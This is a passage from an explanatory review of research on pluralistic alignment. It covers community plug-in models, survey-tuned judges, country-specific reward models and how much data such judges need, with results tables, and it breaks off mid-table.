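Here d₁ is the distribution after the first comment and w₁ is the first community's share of the population. Suppose both left-leaning comments lead to a split of 10/30/60, both centre ones to 20/30/50 and both right-leaning ones to 45/30/25. With equal weights, the average is 25/30/45. If 60% of gun owners leaned right and 20% were in each of the other camps, the weighted average would be 33/30/37. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues suggest party registration as a source for the weights but keep them equal by default.

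### Does the gain come from representing the group?

The researchers tested the selection mode on OpinionQA by checking how often the larger model's most probable answer was also the group's most common one. They compared it with the plain model, a prompted model, and a router that picks one community model from a description instead of reading the comments first. Average accuracy rose from 45.6% for the best of these baselines to 50.8% for Llama-2-13B, and from 53.1% to 56.4% for ChatGPT. The table shows the results by type of group, with the best baseline chosen separately for each row:

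| Groups defined by | Llama-2-13B, best baseline | Llama-2-13B, with community models | ChatGPT, best baseline | ChatGPT, with community models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 47.3 | 54.1 | 48.5 | 54.0 |
| Ideology | 45.7 | 47.1 | 50.3 | 54.6 |
| Religion | 42.2 | 46.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| Race | 47.5 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| Education | 48.9 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| Income | 42.9 | 47.4 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
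| Region | 49.4 | 50.4 | 53.2 | 58.2 |
| Sex | 47.2 | 49.8 | 53.1 | 58.6 |

The gains were not consistently largest for party and ideology, even though all six community models are political. Llama gained 6.8 points for party but only 1.4 for ideology. ChatGPT gained 5.5 points for party, but it gained as much for gender and nearly as much for region.

Part of the explanation may be that politics varies with sex and region, so a comment that sounds conservative could help predict what Southerners think. But reading a worked-out answer might also help the larger model answer the question, regardless of which community the comment represents. The larger model also chooses the comment that seems to suit women or Southerners, so the knowledge of these groups may come from the larger model itself.

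The value-steering test suggests that some of the benefit is not specific to any community. The larger model was given a situation, such as taking down the anonymous forum 4chan, and a value, such as free speech, and had to decide whether the value supports the action, opposes it or could do either. Adding community models raised Llama's accuracy from 35.0% with its best baseline to 52.2%, and ChatGPT's from 65.9% to 73.0%. These gains are larger than those on OpinionQA, even though the task names no community. However, Llama's baseline was barely above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three options, and ChatGPT's gain fell to 0.4 points when the "either" cases were excluded.

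It isn't clear how much the six models differ from each other. The researchers trained each one for a single pass through its data at a learning rate of one millionth. The learning rate sets how much each training step adjusts the weights. Suh and colleagues, who also used LoRA, trained a Mistral model on survey data at a rate 200 times as high. The two projects used different data, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but such light training may have left the community models close to the original Mistral. In the paper's printed examples, most of the six comments on taking down 4chan weigh harm against free speech in the same measured tone, and it's hard to tell which came from the left and which from the right.

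The paper doesn't report the obvious control of replacing the six comments with six from the untrained Mistral model. If accuracy rose by as much, the partisan training would have contributed nothing to the gain.

### The right answer with the wrong distribution

Suh and colleagues ran the selection mode on the same 500 contentious questions and 22 groups they used to test their own survey-trained models, with the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 as the larger model. In their version, they prompt every community model to answer as a member of the group, so even the models trained on left-leaning text write as Republicans when the group is Republicans.

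The most probable answer was correct on 27.3% of questions with a plain prompt and 44.4% with the method. This confirms that the method can improve top-choice accuracy, but the starting point was much lower than in the original study, where plain ChatGPT scored 53.1%. An accuracy of 27.3% is about what guessing among four options would give. The two studies used different selections of questions and different versions of GPT-3.5, which may account for some of the difference.

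The distance from the real distributions was 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 for a uniform guess. On the General Social Survey it was 0.279, against 0.208 for a uniform guess. The survey-trained models had distances of about 0.1 on both.

A judge can correctly predict a group's most popular answer and still be hardly closer to the group's distribution of answers than a uniform guess, like the earlier judge that gave 97% to one option. If a judge is that confident in a wrong option, its distance from the group's distribution is usually larger.

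The likely cause is the larger model's overconfidence, not the community models. Llama-2-7B-chat, which had no plug-ins, scored 0.308 in the same test before survey training. A developer could use a less overconfident base model as the larger model. But in the original study, the base versions were about 10 points less accurate in the selection mode, at 40.5% for Llama and 47.4% for ChatGPT. This may be because they are worse at following the instruction to choose a comment.

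### Averaging over communities, and adding a missing one

The result on distances also doesn't test the averaging mode, which is meant for predicting distributions. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues tested that mode on countries in GlobalOpinionQA. With Llama-2-13B, the average Jensen-Shannon distance fell from 0.322 for the best baseline to 0.286, and with ChatGPT it fell from 0.390 to 0.316. With the base versions of both models it fell to 0.274. The improvement was largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria, as one would expect from models trained mostly on American text. Wu and Bodhwani say the method targeted subgroups for steering and countries for distributions, so the original study never tested averaging on the US groups that its partisan models should fit best.

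Averaging predictions can reduce their Wasserstein distance from the group's actual split, whatever the comments contain. For example, a group might split 30/30/40 across three ordered options. If one comment leads an overconfident model to put all its probability on the first option and another leads it to put all of it on the last, the distances are 1.1 and 0.9. The average of the two predictions, 50/0/50, has a distance of only 0.3 because their errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel.

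This probably explains some of ChatGPT's improvement. In a check on OpinionQA, community models raised the entropy of its answers, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, from 0.40 to 0.71. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the base version also moved closer to the country polls while its entropy hardly changed, from 1.07 to 1.06.

Adding plug-ins for communities that were missing gives better evidence that plug-ins carry information about a community. The researchers trained one extra model per continent on CultureBank, a collection of cultural knowledge from online communities. Adding the Asian model to the original six reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and adding the African model reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. Results for unrelated countries stayed about the same. If a seventh comment helped for purely general reasons, it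 should have improved results for those countries too.

These reductions are small, though, at 0.015 to 0.02 on a distance of about 0.3. If all seven models have equal weight, the new one supplies only a seventh of the final answer, even on questions about its own continent. A developer who wants a judge for Nigeria could give the African model much more weight, but the paper doesn't test this.

Adding models for new communities can also make a judge worse for existing ones. When the researchers combined all the continental models with the six partisan ones, ChatGPT's distance on the country polls improved from 0.316 to 0.300, but its error on US groups rose from 0.346 to 0.470. With more comments to choose from, the larger model may more often have picked one unrelated to American opinion.

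### Does the larger model follow the comments?

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues tested how much the larger model uses the community models' comments in summary mode. They used a separate model to judge whether one text implies another. On average, only 51.2% of the comments implied at least one sentence of the final answer. The larger model also added material of its own, since 33.8% of the sentences in its answers didn't follow from any comment.

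About 57.7% of comments from the models trained on social media were reflected in the larger model's answer, compared with 44.7% from the models trained on news. The researchers found no significant bias against the left, centre or right. Still, if about half of the comments aren't reflected in the answer, a developer can't assume that including a community's model gives that community influence over it.

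The summaries covered more views than the baselines. The same checking model measured the share of values relevant to a situation that appeared in each answer, and this share rose by 28% for Llama and 50% for ChatGPT over the best baseline. Five annotators also preferred ChatGPT's summaries. Larger models benefited more. Llama-2-7B covered slightly fewer values with community models than without them, while the 70-billion-parameter version covered 36% with them and 19% without.

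### Tests on health questions

These gains didn't carry over to health. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the original community models with eight larger models on subjects such as vaccination and organ donation, and simple prompts usually did better. For example, when ChatGPT answered opinion questions on behalf of a named group, it was right 58.6% of the time with a simple prompt and 48.7% with the community models.

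Part of the problem was that the comments themselves missed relevant values. When the situation was donating a kidney with only one left, none of the six comments mentioned autonomy or religious belief. Together, the six comments covered 47.8% of the relevant values, but the final summaries covered only about 15% to 25%. Some of this loss may come from the scoring, which checks one sentence at a time and so favours longer answers. ChatGPT's summaries averaged about 5 sentences, and its prompted answers about 12.

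Shetty and colleagues also ran a test close to the missing control. They replaced the community models with untrained Mistral models playing roles such as a community health worker or a patient, and had GPT-4o pick six relevant roles for each situation. These models' comments covered 44.2% of the values, nearly as many as the trained models' comments, and using ten roles raised coverage to 49.4%. This isn't a clean test of the partisan training, because GPT-4o chose the roles to suit each situation, but it suggests that a developer could get much the same range of values without that training.

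In a role-driven framework for healthcare, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, took this idea further. For each question, the model DeepSeek-R1 invents six personas, each with its own core value, ethical theory, duty, emotion and role. One persona might be a "Public Health Steward" who wants to reduce harm to the population. Qwen2.5-7B writes a comment for each, and the larger model uses the comments in the same three modes. Their results for seven larger models give these averages:

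| Health test | Plain model | Modular Pluralism | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant values covered (higher is better) | 26.9% | 20.3% | 29.9% |
| Opinion questions for a named group (higher is better) | 53.8% | 46.1% | 49.0% |
| Situations judged by a named value (higher is better) | 53.5% | 44.1% | 45.7% |
| Distance from country polls (lower is better) | 0.368 | 0.318 | 0.263 |
| Distance on moral dilemmas (lower is better) | 0.302 | 0.218 | 0.247 |

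On opinion questions, the plain model beat Modular Pluralism for all seven larger models. Modular Pluralism was better at matching distributions. It beat the plain model on country polls in six of seven cases and had the lowest distance from the target on moral dilemmas in all seven. The moral dilemma test doesn't measure any community's opinion, though, because its target is a 50/50 split when a dilemma is ambiguous and certainty when it isn't.

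The country polls are the most relevant to the puzzle, because the personas' comments brought the larger models closer to those countries' answers than the community models' comments did, even though the personas weren't trained on any country's text. This is hard to explain if the benefit comes mainly from community training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Modular Pluralism, since its partisan models weren't trained on most of these countries' text either.

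The quality of the comments seems to matter a great deal. When Zhong and colleagues had the much larger DeepSeek-V3 write them instead of Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on the opinion questions rose from 49.0% to 59.0%, above the plain model's accuracy. The steering scores in the paper's main text are higher than those in its detailed results for the Qwen version, and may come from the DeepSeek version. A small model's weak comments can therefore limit a larger model's accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3 is too large for a community to train cheaply for itself.

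Zhong and colleagues also reran Modular Pluralism on part of its original, general test set, with Llama-2-13B as the larger model. It scored 34.5% on steering and had a distance of 0.56, far worse than the original study's results of about 50% and 0.29. The gap may be due to an unusual sample, since they used only the first 1,000 cases for each test, or the rerun may have differed in some detail. The personas did slightly better than the rerun on steering, at 37.7%, and much better on distance, at 0.38.

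*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, neither trains the commentators nor gives them personas. It chooses six values that bear on a question and pushes a model's internal activity towards each one in turn while the model writes a comment. This gave a steering score of 37.3% and a distance of 0.25 on the same general tests. The three health papers share several authors, so they aren't independent, and two of them used Modular Pluralism as the baseline.

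### When is a plug-in worth using?

The main practical advantage of a plug-in is that a community needs only its own text, not labels. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), models trained directly on labelled examples from the test's own domain did much better than Modular Pluralism. But by the paper's own account, its approach offers no improvement without such labels, while Modular Pluralism can be applied to a new dataset as it is.

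Plug-ins also work with closed models because they don't require changing the larger model's weights. The summary mode needs only text. The averaging mode also needs the larger model's answer probabilities. If the provider doesn't reveal them, the developer has to ask the model each question many times and count the answers to estimate them.

Because each community model is separate, a developer can add, replace or remove one without retraining the others. A forum could train its own model and share only the comments it generates. Its members could then read those comments and object to any that misrepresent them, which they can't do with a change in a judge's weights. Reviewing the comments only helps if the larger model uses them, so the developer would have to check the final verdicts too.

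The amount of extra computation depends on the mode. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues estimate that six 7-billion-parameter models add about 10% to the computation of a 405-billion-parameter model. For the selection mode they estimate 1.7%, assuming that only one community model has to run. But as they describe that mode, the larger model reads all six comments before choosing, so all six community models have to run. In the averaging mode, the larger model answers six times instead of once, which adds far more computation than the plug-ins do.

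None of these studies used plug-ins to score chatbot replies, although the selection mode could be adapted to do so. The community model would comment on each reply, and the larger model would read the comment before giving a score. A developer should compare these scores with the community's own ratings, then repeat the test with comments from a copy of the small model that wasn't trained on the community's data.

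## Does the judge learn the group, or people in general?

Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another approve of a policy. A judge predicts 30% for both groups before fine-tuning and 60% for both after. Its average error has fallen from 30 percentage points to 10, and its predictions have improved for each group, but it hasn't learned how the groups differ, only that people in general like the policy more than it had predicted.

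Occhipinti and colleagues saw prompted judges improve in this way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges rated the politeness of workplace emails at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58. Adding a demographic profile usually raised the judges' ratings, bringing them closer to those of the named group. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group differs from everyone else. Modular Pluralism's political plug-ins may be another case, since they helped ChatGPT as much with the opinions of men and women as with those of party supporters.

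Tuning gives a judge more room to improve by learning about people in general. When the training data cover many groups, an error that affects all of them adds more to the loss than an error about one group, so training tends to fix the shared error first. When the data cover only one group, they don't show which of that group's preferences are unusual.

### Naming the wrong level of education

The group-swap test gives the clearest evidence that tuning can teach a model real differences between groups. It names one group in the prompt and scores the prediction against another group's answers. Suh and colleagues ran it with Llama-2-7B on six levels of education, from people who never finished high school to postgraduates. Real respondents' answers differ more between groups whose levels of education are further apart. The tuned model's errors likewise grew as the level named in the prompt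 got further from the level it was scored against, while the untuned model's errors showed no such pattern.

The training records covered only two of the six education levels, "less than high school" and "college graduate", so the model had to infer the other four. For the three that lie between those two, a rough sense of their order might have been enough. The fourth, postgraduates, lies outside that range. Suh and colleagues found similar patterns for party, ideology and age, even though the training records named no age groups. For race, the model failed on people recorded as "other".

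Suh and colleagues show heat maps of the real and predicted differences between groups side by side, but they don't calculate how much of the real difference the model preserves. Cao and colleagues measured the effect of naming the wrong country and found that it was small. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn real differences between groups even if most of its improvement comes from learning how people in general answer polls.

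The tuned model's knowledge of the unseen groups probably came from its original training. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, looked for such knowledge inside an untuned Mistral-7B, using 169 groups defined by two traits each, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. He measured the distance between each pair of groups in Pew surveys and in the model's internal activations when the prompt named each group. In the best-matching places inside the model, the two sets of distances had a rank correlation of about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party, or by education and income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for groups defined by race and religion. These figures account for his having searched more than 1,000 places.

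The model hardly used this knowledge when it answered. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved its answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the new group. Robbani suggests that survey training may therefore re-teach a model information it already contains. He also trained a simple predictor on the numbers from one of the best places. As in the opening problem, its predictions were closer to the survey results on average, by 21% to 31% compared with the model's own answers, but they gave almost no indication of which groups would agree more with a given question.

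### Contradicting the general model

The question is harder to answer with preference labels, because they come with no response distributions to compare. Oh and colleagues addressed it with their second test set, which contains only the pairs where a country's rater made a different choice from the one the general reward model predicted. The untuned model scores 0% on this set, so a score of 50% doesn't mean guessing, whereas on an ordinary test it would.

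The table shows the percentage of pairs that each version of OpenAssistant's reward model ranked correctly, averaged across the seven countries. The figures for agreeing pairs, where the rater and the general model prefer the same reply, are calculated from the published figures in the other two columns.

| Training | Contradicting pairs | Agreeing pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 58.6 |
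| All of a country's pairs | 27.4 | 87 | 62.1 |
| Disagreements only | 63.0 | 36 | 46.9 |
| SCPO, default settings | 40.6 | 78 | 62.7 |
| SCPO, tuned settings | 28.7 | 88 | 63.4 |

Training only on disagreements taught the model to contradict the general model, but not when to do so. It scored best on the pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the general model, reversing the general model's verdict on 63% of them. But it also reversed 64% of the verdicts that the raters agreed with. A program that reversed 64% of all verdicts at random would do just as well.

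Ordinary tuning was more selective. It reversed 27% of the verdicts that the country's raters disagreed with and 13% of those they agreed with, a difference of 14 percentage points. SCPO with its default settings, which filters for disagreements and then gives the largest ones less weight, reversed 41% and 22% respectively, a difference of 19 points. This wider gap is better evidence of learning than SCPO's 0.6-point lead in overall accuracy. The improvement is less visible in overall accuracy because the raters agreed with more verdicts than they disagreed with, so there were more correct verdicts to reverse by mistake than wrong ones to fix.

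A developer therefore faces a trade-off. An extra reversal improves accuracy only if the country disagrees with the original verdict, so a judge should reverse a verdict only when disagreement is more likely than not. Stricter filtering doesn't take this likelihood into account. When Oh and colleagues trained only on pairs where the general model gave the rater's choice a probability below 10%, the score on contradicting pairs was 53.7% and overall accuracy was 45.6%. With a cut-off of 90%, the figures were 20.8% and 61.3%. They interpret the higher score on contradicting pairs as evidence that strict filtering selects more distinctive preferences. However, the strictly filtered model reversed about 60% of the agreeing pairs, compared with 53.7% of the contradicting ones, so its score doesn't support that interpretation.

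Even a well-chosen reversal may have nothing to do with the country. The general model sometimes prefers a plainly bad reply, as it did for the Canadian who wanted to learn Japanese, and any sensible set of raters would teach a model to correct that error. Oh and colleagues say that the contradicting pairs shouldn't be taken to capture authentic cultural values. They could have tested each country's model on the other six countries' pairs. If the Chilean model corrected as many Canadian pairs as the Canadian model did, both would have learned to judge replies better in general.

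It's also unclear how high a good judge could score. A rater who clicks on the wrong reply will often contradict the general model by accident, so mistaken labels are overrepresented in this test set. About 41% of the labels contradict the general model. If raters recorded the wrong preference in a random 10% of all pairs, a judge that always predicted their real preferences would score about 85% on the contradicting pairs. Its score would fall to 69% if raters were wrong 20% of the time, and to 48% if they were wrong 30% of the time.

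No one has measured the slip rate for these pairs. If independent slips caused all the inconsistencies that Kirk and colleagues found between participants' ratings and rankings of whole conversations, the rate would be about 13% and the ceiling about 81%. A national judge's ceiling would be even lower, because people within a country disagree and the judge isn't told which of them is asking.

### One judge for fifteen forums, or fifteen judges?

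Goyal and colleagues used Reddit votes to compare one pooled model, trained on about 60,000 comments from all 15 forums, with 15 local models, each trained on about 4,000 comments from a single forum. The table shows AUROC, which for the local models is averaged over the forums. XGBoost is a classifier that combines many small decision trees.

| Type of model | Pooled | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
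| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Local training beat pooled training every time, but by only 0.01 for the best encoder. That lead may be chance, since the local ModernBERT scores typically varied by 0.04 from forum to forum. However, each local model had a fifteenth of the data, and the pooled models would probably have done worse with only 4,000 comments.

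One interpretation is that the forums mostly value the same things, but the pattern across the four models points to another. Logistic regression gained the most from local training, which its fixed weights would explain. When trained on all the forums at once, it gives each feature of a comment a single weight, so it has to treat polite language the same way in advice forums, which reward it, and in gaming forums, which don't. Separate models can give each forum its own weights. For example, asking questions raised the predicted value of a comment in the question-and-answer and science forums and lowered it in the advice and politics forums.

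The other three models can combine features, so they can give politeness more weight in a comment about debt than in one about a video game. They can identify a forum from its subject, as Kumar and colleagues' reward models may have done. The logistic regression result is therefore better evidence that standards differ between forums, while ModernBERT's result suggests that one pooled judge can learn most of those differences from the text.

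Many communities don't reveal themselves this way. A message about struggling with a loss, for example, may not show whether the writer is devout. Local training, or an input that names the community, should help more in such cases than it did on Reddit, where the forums differ in subject.

### When a profile works as a name tag

A model can also seem to learn about groups when it is really learning about individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States, covering the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment of short texts and conversations. They tuned Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text.

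They trained versions of the model on four kinds of input: the text alone; the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education; the text plus an arbitrary ID number for the rater; and all of these together. They tested each version on new texts rated by people from the training data and on ratings by people who were not in the training data, and repeated every run 30 times.

For familiar raters, the demographic details improved predictions on all five tasks, but this may not show that the judge learned the group. The ID number, which carries no information about any group, improved predictions much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no real difference. For new raters, the demographic details barely improved predictions over the text alone.

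Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using the profiles to identify individual raters. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were white women aged 50 to 59 with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so his profile was enough to identify him. When they divided the raters by how many people shared their profile, the gains from demographics were largest for those with a unique profile. They found no consistent or substantial gain for the most common profiles.

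If one member's labels are in both the training and the test data, a community judge might learn that member's habits but seem to have learned the community's. Oh and colleagues avoided this by splitting PRISM by person.

Demographic groups may still judge text differently despite this result. The model had to predict one rating for each person, and a small difference between groups rarely changes which rating is most likely. Using part of the same data, Occhipinti and colleagues found that Black raters differed from the average rater on offensiveness by only about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. A model that captured this gap exactly might still make almost the same predictions. The training data for the test on new raters also contained only 183 people for offensiveness, and few of them shared any one profile. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work with the opposite result,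 in which adding demographics improved predictions and adding ID numbers made them worse than using the text alone.

On texts that divided the raters, the version with ID numbers did come closer to the real distribution of ratings than the text-only version. A judge trained on identifiable members could therefore predict each member's rating and combine the predictions, which would preserve disagreements that a single group label would hide. It would need ratings from every member it was meant to represent, or at least from a fair sample of them.

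### Why surveys reveal groups and single ratings hide them

The surveys and the text ratings give such different results partly because their data take different forms. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another approve of a statement. Two people from different groups will disagree about it 50% of the time, and two people from the first group 48% of the time. Almost all the disagreement in single answers is therefore between individuals, which makes the group difference hard for a model to learn. If a pollster interviews 1,000 people in each group and the model is trained on the resulting shares, the 10-point gap is much clearer, because its typical chance error is only about 2 points. Suh and colleagues trained on such shares, while Orlikowski and colleagues and Oh and colleagues trained on one person's judgment at a time.

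The groups in the survey test also had more to disagree about. Suh and colleagues used OpinionQA's contentious questions, on which groups differ unusually widely, while few people's views on the politeness of a workplace email depend on their education. A developer can likewise choose training questions that divide the groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) builds preference pairs from Pew surveys for 13 groups. When it compares groups along one trait, it leaves out any question on which they all have the same most popular answer, because such a question can't teach a model to tell them apart.

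This filter resembles SCPO's but should be safer, because it selects for disagreement between groups of people rather than disagreement with a model. A tuned judge can satisfy SCPO's filter by reversing the model's verdicts. However, selecting for disagreement between groups drops some questions on which the groups really differ. If 90% of one group and 55% of another choose "agree", the question is dropped because both groups have the same most popular answer.

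Naming the group in the input helps only if training has linked the name to that group's opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) added descriptions of demographic groups to the prompts of existing reward models, and most of the models matched the named group's opinions less well than they did with no description. Suh and colleagues trained their model on the same questions with different groups and different answers, so it could fit all the records only by using the group's name.

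A judge trained on one community never gets that contrast. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) tested a model trained on the majority answers of a single demographic group in Pew surveys. On new political questions, the model gave that group's position by default 93% of the time after training, and its success rate at answering for whichever group the prompt named fell from 46% to 31%. Before this training, it already gave the position of very liberal Democrats on 82% of the questions, so a judge for that group could score well without having learned anything about it.

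If a developer keeps a separate judge for each community, it doesn't matter that a judge can no longer predict other groups' answers. But the swap test becomes useless, because changing the group's name in the prompt may not change the judge's answers even when it has learned its own community well. The developer can instead train a second judge on the same amount of data from a different community and test both on the first community's held-back answers. The first judge's lead over the second is the part of its improvement that comes from learning about that community rather than people in general.

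## How little data is enough?

Comparing a judge with one trained on another community requires data from both communities, and many would struggle to supply enough for a single judge. Published figures for what counts as a small amount of data range from one label to a few thousand, but they measure different things. A developer may have too few people to ask, too few questions or reply pairs that those people have judged, too little data from other groups to train on first, or too little text.

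Zhao and colleagues needed only 15 or 20 samples from a new group, but each was a complete poll result, and GPO had already trained on thousands of results from other groups. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tuned a model on ratings of 36 statements from each of just 74 people. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, adapted judges with as few as 32 labelled reply pairs from existing datasets. (A different team, also cited as Cao and colleagues, trained models on the World Values Survey.) *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2025) used 50 comments. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used one human label per test run, but that label was a whole country's most common answer.

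| Study | People behind the group's data | Labelled data from the group | Other groups' data used first | Unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | All the group's members in national polls | 3,229 poll results | None first; 21 other groups trained alongside | None |
| Suh and colleagues, new groups | None | None | 22 groups, 3,229 results each | None |
| Zhao and colleagues, US groups | All the group's members in national polls | 15 or 20 poll results | About 9 to 18 groups, 500 results each | None |
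| Oh and colleagues | More than 20 | Roughly 700 to 2,600 pairs (estimated from test sets) | A general reward model's labels | None |
| Goyal and colleagues | Unknown number of voters | About 4,000 comments per forum | None | None |
| Choi and colleagues | 74 | 36 ratings per person | None | None |
| *JudgeProfile* | Varies by dataset | 32 to 256 pairs, or about 2,000 | None | None |
| Luo and colleagues, country test | None | 50 machine-written comments per viewpoint | None | None |
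| Mahbub and colleagues | A national survey | None, or one majority answer per run | None | None |
| Chu and colleagues | An outlet's journalists | None | None | 384 articles on average |
| Jiang and colleagues | 72,186 or 182,788 users | None | None | 4.76 million tweets |

The table's last column has the widest range, but the two text studies used different models and tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much a developer gains by using millions of posts instead of hundreds of articles.

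### How many people?

The number of people who answer limits how exactly anyone can know a group's opinion, whatever the training method. If a share p of the group agrees and n randomly chosen members answer, the standard error of the measured share is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a group is evenly split on a question, the standard error of its measured split is 5 percentage points with 100 respondents and 10 points with 25. With only 25 respondents, the group will appear more lopsided than 60/40 nearly a quarter of the time.

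A poll has an advantage in a small community because it can reach most of the members. If 100 members of a 150-member congregation answer, only 50 opinions remain unknown, and the error is about 3 points instead of the 5 expected from 100 answers in a large population. This assumes that the 50 who didn't answer have similar opinions to those who did, which may not be true if they are the least active members.

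A small poll is also a baseline for the judge. If a group's opinions are spread evenly across four ordered options, asking 25 random members gives a distribution about 0.07 from the whole group's, in rescaled Wasserstein distance. The best survey-trained model from Suh and colleagues was 0.094 away from the polls. For a single question, asking 25 members is probably more accurate than tuning a model. Tuning is useful when there are thousands of questions or replies to judge.

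Testing a judge also uses up data. If a judge ranks 60% of reply pairs correctly, a test on 100 pairs has a standard error of 4.9 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 2,400 pairs. Ordinary tuning improved the PRISM countries' judges by 3.6 points on average, which is less than the standard error on 100 pairs. Comparing the old and new judges on the same pairs reduces the number needed, but a small community could still need more labels to detect such an improvement than to produce it.

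### How many questions?

Suh and colleagues ran the clearest test of how accuracy grows with the amount of survey data. They trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on random subsets containing 25%, 50%, 75% and 87.5% of SubPOP, then tested them on OpinionQA. Training on a quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it.

That quarter still has about 17,500 records, or roughly 800 questions for each of the 22 groups, far more than a congregation could answer. Training on a quarter of the data may also be an easier test than it sounds. If the researchers sampled individual records, each with one group's answers to one question, nearly all of the 3,229 questions would still appear for at least one group. The models would then have had less data on each group but almost the same range of subjects.

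On a chart with logarithmic axes, the distance fell in roughly a straight line as the data grew. This corresponds to a power law:

distance = a × (amount of data)^−b

Mistral-7B reached a distance of 0.096 with the full dataset, and Suh and colleagues estimate that it would reach 0.07 with 25 times as much data. These two figures imply that b is about 0.1, so doubling the data cuts the distance by only 6% to 7%. If the groups stayed the same, 25 times the data would mean about 80,000 questions, or about 1,300 polls like the 53 in SubPOP. The share of the gap closed would rise from 47% to 68%.

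The projection is a rough guess. The researchers measured five amounts of data that differ by a factor of 4 at most, then extended the line by a further factor of 25. Other curves would fit almost as well. One that levels off at 0.08 can stay within 0.001 of Mistral's line over the measured range, yet it gives 0.084 instead of 0.070 with 25 times the data. New questions would also increasingly repeat old ones, which would slow the improvement, although questions on a neglected subject such as guns might help more than average. The three models had similar slopes, which Suh and colleagues take as a sign that the rate of improvement depends on the data rather than the model. But all three are small models from 2023, so a current model might improve at a different rate.

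The line is no more reliable for small amounts of data. Extended downwards, it reaches Mistral's untrained score at about 1% of the data, or roughly 30 questions per group. That would mean training on fewer questions doesn't help at all, but nobody tested training sets that small.

### Examples from Nigeria, and pairs thrown away

Zhao and colleagues tested small numbers of examples for one country, Nigeria. Using Llama-2-13B and Nigeria's answers in GlobalOpinionQA, they gave each method more and more examples and repeated the test with three random seeds. GPO's alignment score improved with fewer than ten examples. Fine-tuning the language model on Nigeria's answers alone, or training a reward model on them, also improved the score, but much more slowly. Adding the examples to an untuned model's prompt helped at first, then stopped helping and gave less consistent results.

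As in its other tests, GPO had already trained on other groups' answers, so ten examples may be enough to show which surveyed countries Nigeria resembles. A judge for a forum with no data from comparable forums will probably progress more like the single-country methods.

SCPO, the method that filters and weights preference pairs, reduces the number of pairs used in training but not the number that raters have to label. Its filter compares the general model's verdict with the rater's, so raters must label every pair before the filter can discard any. Oh and colleagues report that the filter keeps about half of a country's pairs when it uses OpenAssistant's reward model, and about a third with Tülu 3. They call the method up to 280% more data-efficient than training on all the pairs. That figure should be 180%, since using 36% of the data makes a method 2.8 times as efficient.

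The largest saving also came at a cost, since training on the filtered third left Tülu 3 slightly less accurate than no tuning at all. With OpenAssistant's model, Oh and colleagues varied how much the filter kept:

| Pairs kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 75% | 61.3 |
| 58% | 63.7 |
| 41% | 61.0 |
| 32% | 57.8 |
| 18% | 49.8 |
| 11% | 45.6 |
| Untuned model | 58.6 |

When the filter kept only a third of the pairs, training on them was worse than not training at all. Since the filter selects disagreements, the smallest sets are also the most one-sided, so this table doesn't show what happens when a country simply has fewer labels. The random control is a better guide. Training on a random 58% of the pairs gave 60.3%, compared with 61.1% for all the pairs with the same weighting, a difference within the range of chance.

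### Tuning on 74 people

Choi and colleagues asked whether a small pilot survey is enough to reproduce a whole population's answers. They used a survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half true and half false, on a four-point scale. The survey also recorded each person's demographics, habits of thought, news sources and feelings about the disease. The researchers used a random 5% (74 people) as the pilot and tested every method on the other 1,392.

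The researchers tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA in two ways. One version wrote its answer as text, and the other had an added classification layer that chose among the four ratings and "have not seen it". They also tried prompts containing the person's profile, with or without the answers of five people from the pilot. Some prompts asked for all 36 ratings at once and others for one at a time.

Each person gets a discernment score, which is their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. Choi and colleagues used it to test three kinds of fidelity. Individual fidelity is the correlation between people's predicted and real scores. Marginal fidelity is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real spread of scores across the population. Structural fidelity concerns the links between discernment and 12 traits, such as age and trust in intuition. If x stands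 for the 12 real correlations and y for the predicted ones, the measure is:

agreement = 2 × Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

It equals 1 when every correlation matches, and falls when predictions have the wrong direction or exaggerate the strength of a link.

| Method | Structural (higher is better) | Marginal (lower is better) | Individual (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
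| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
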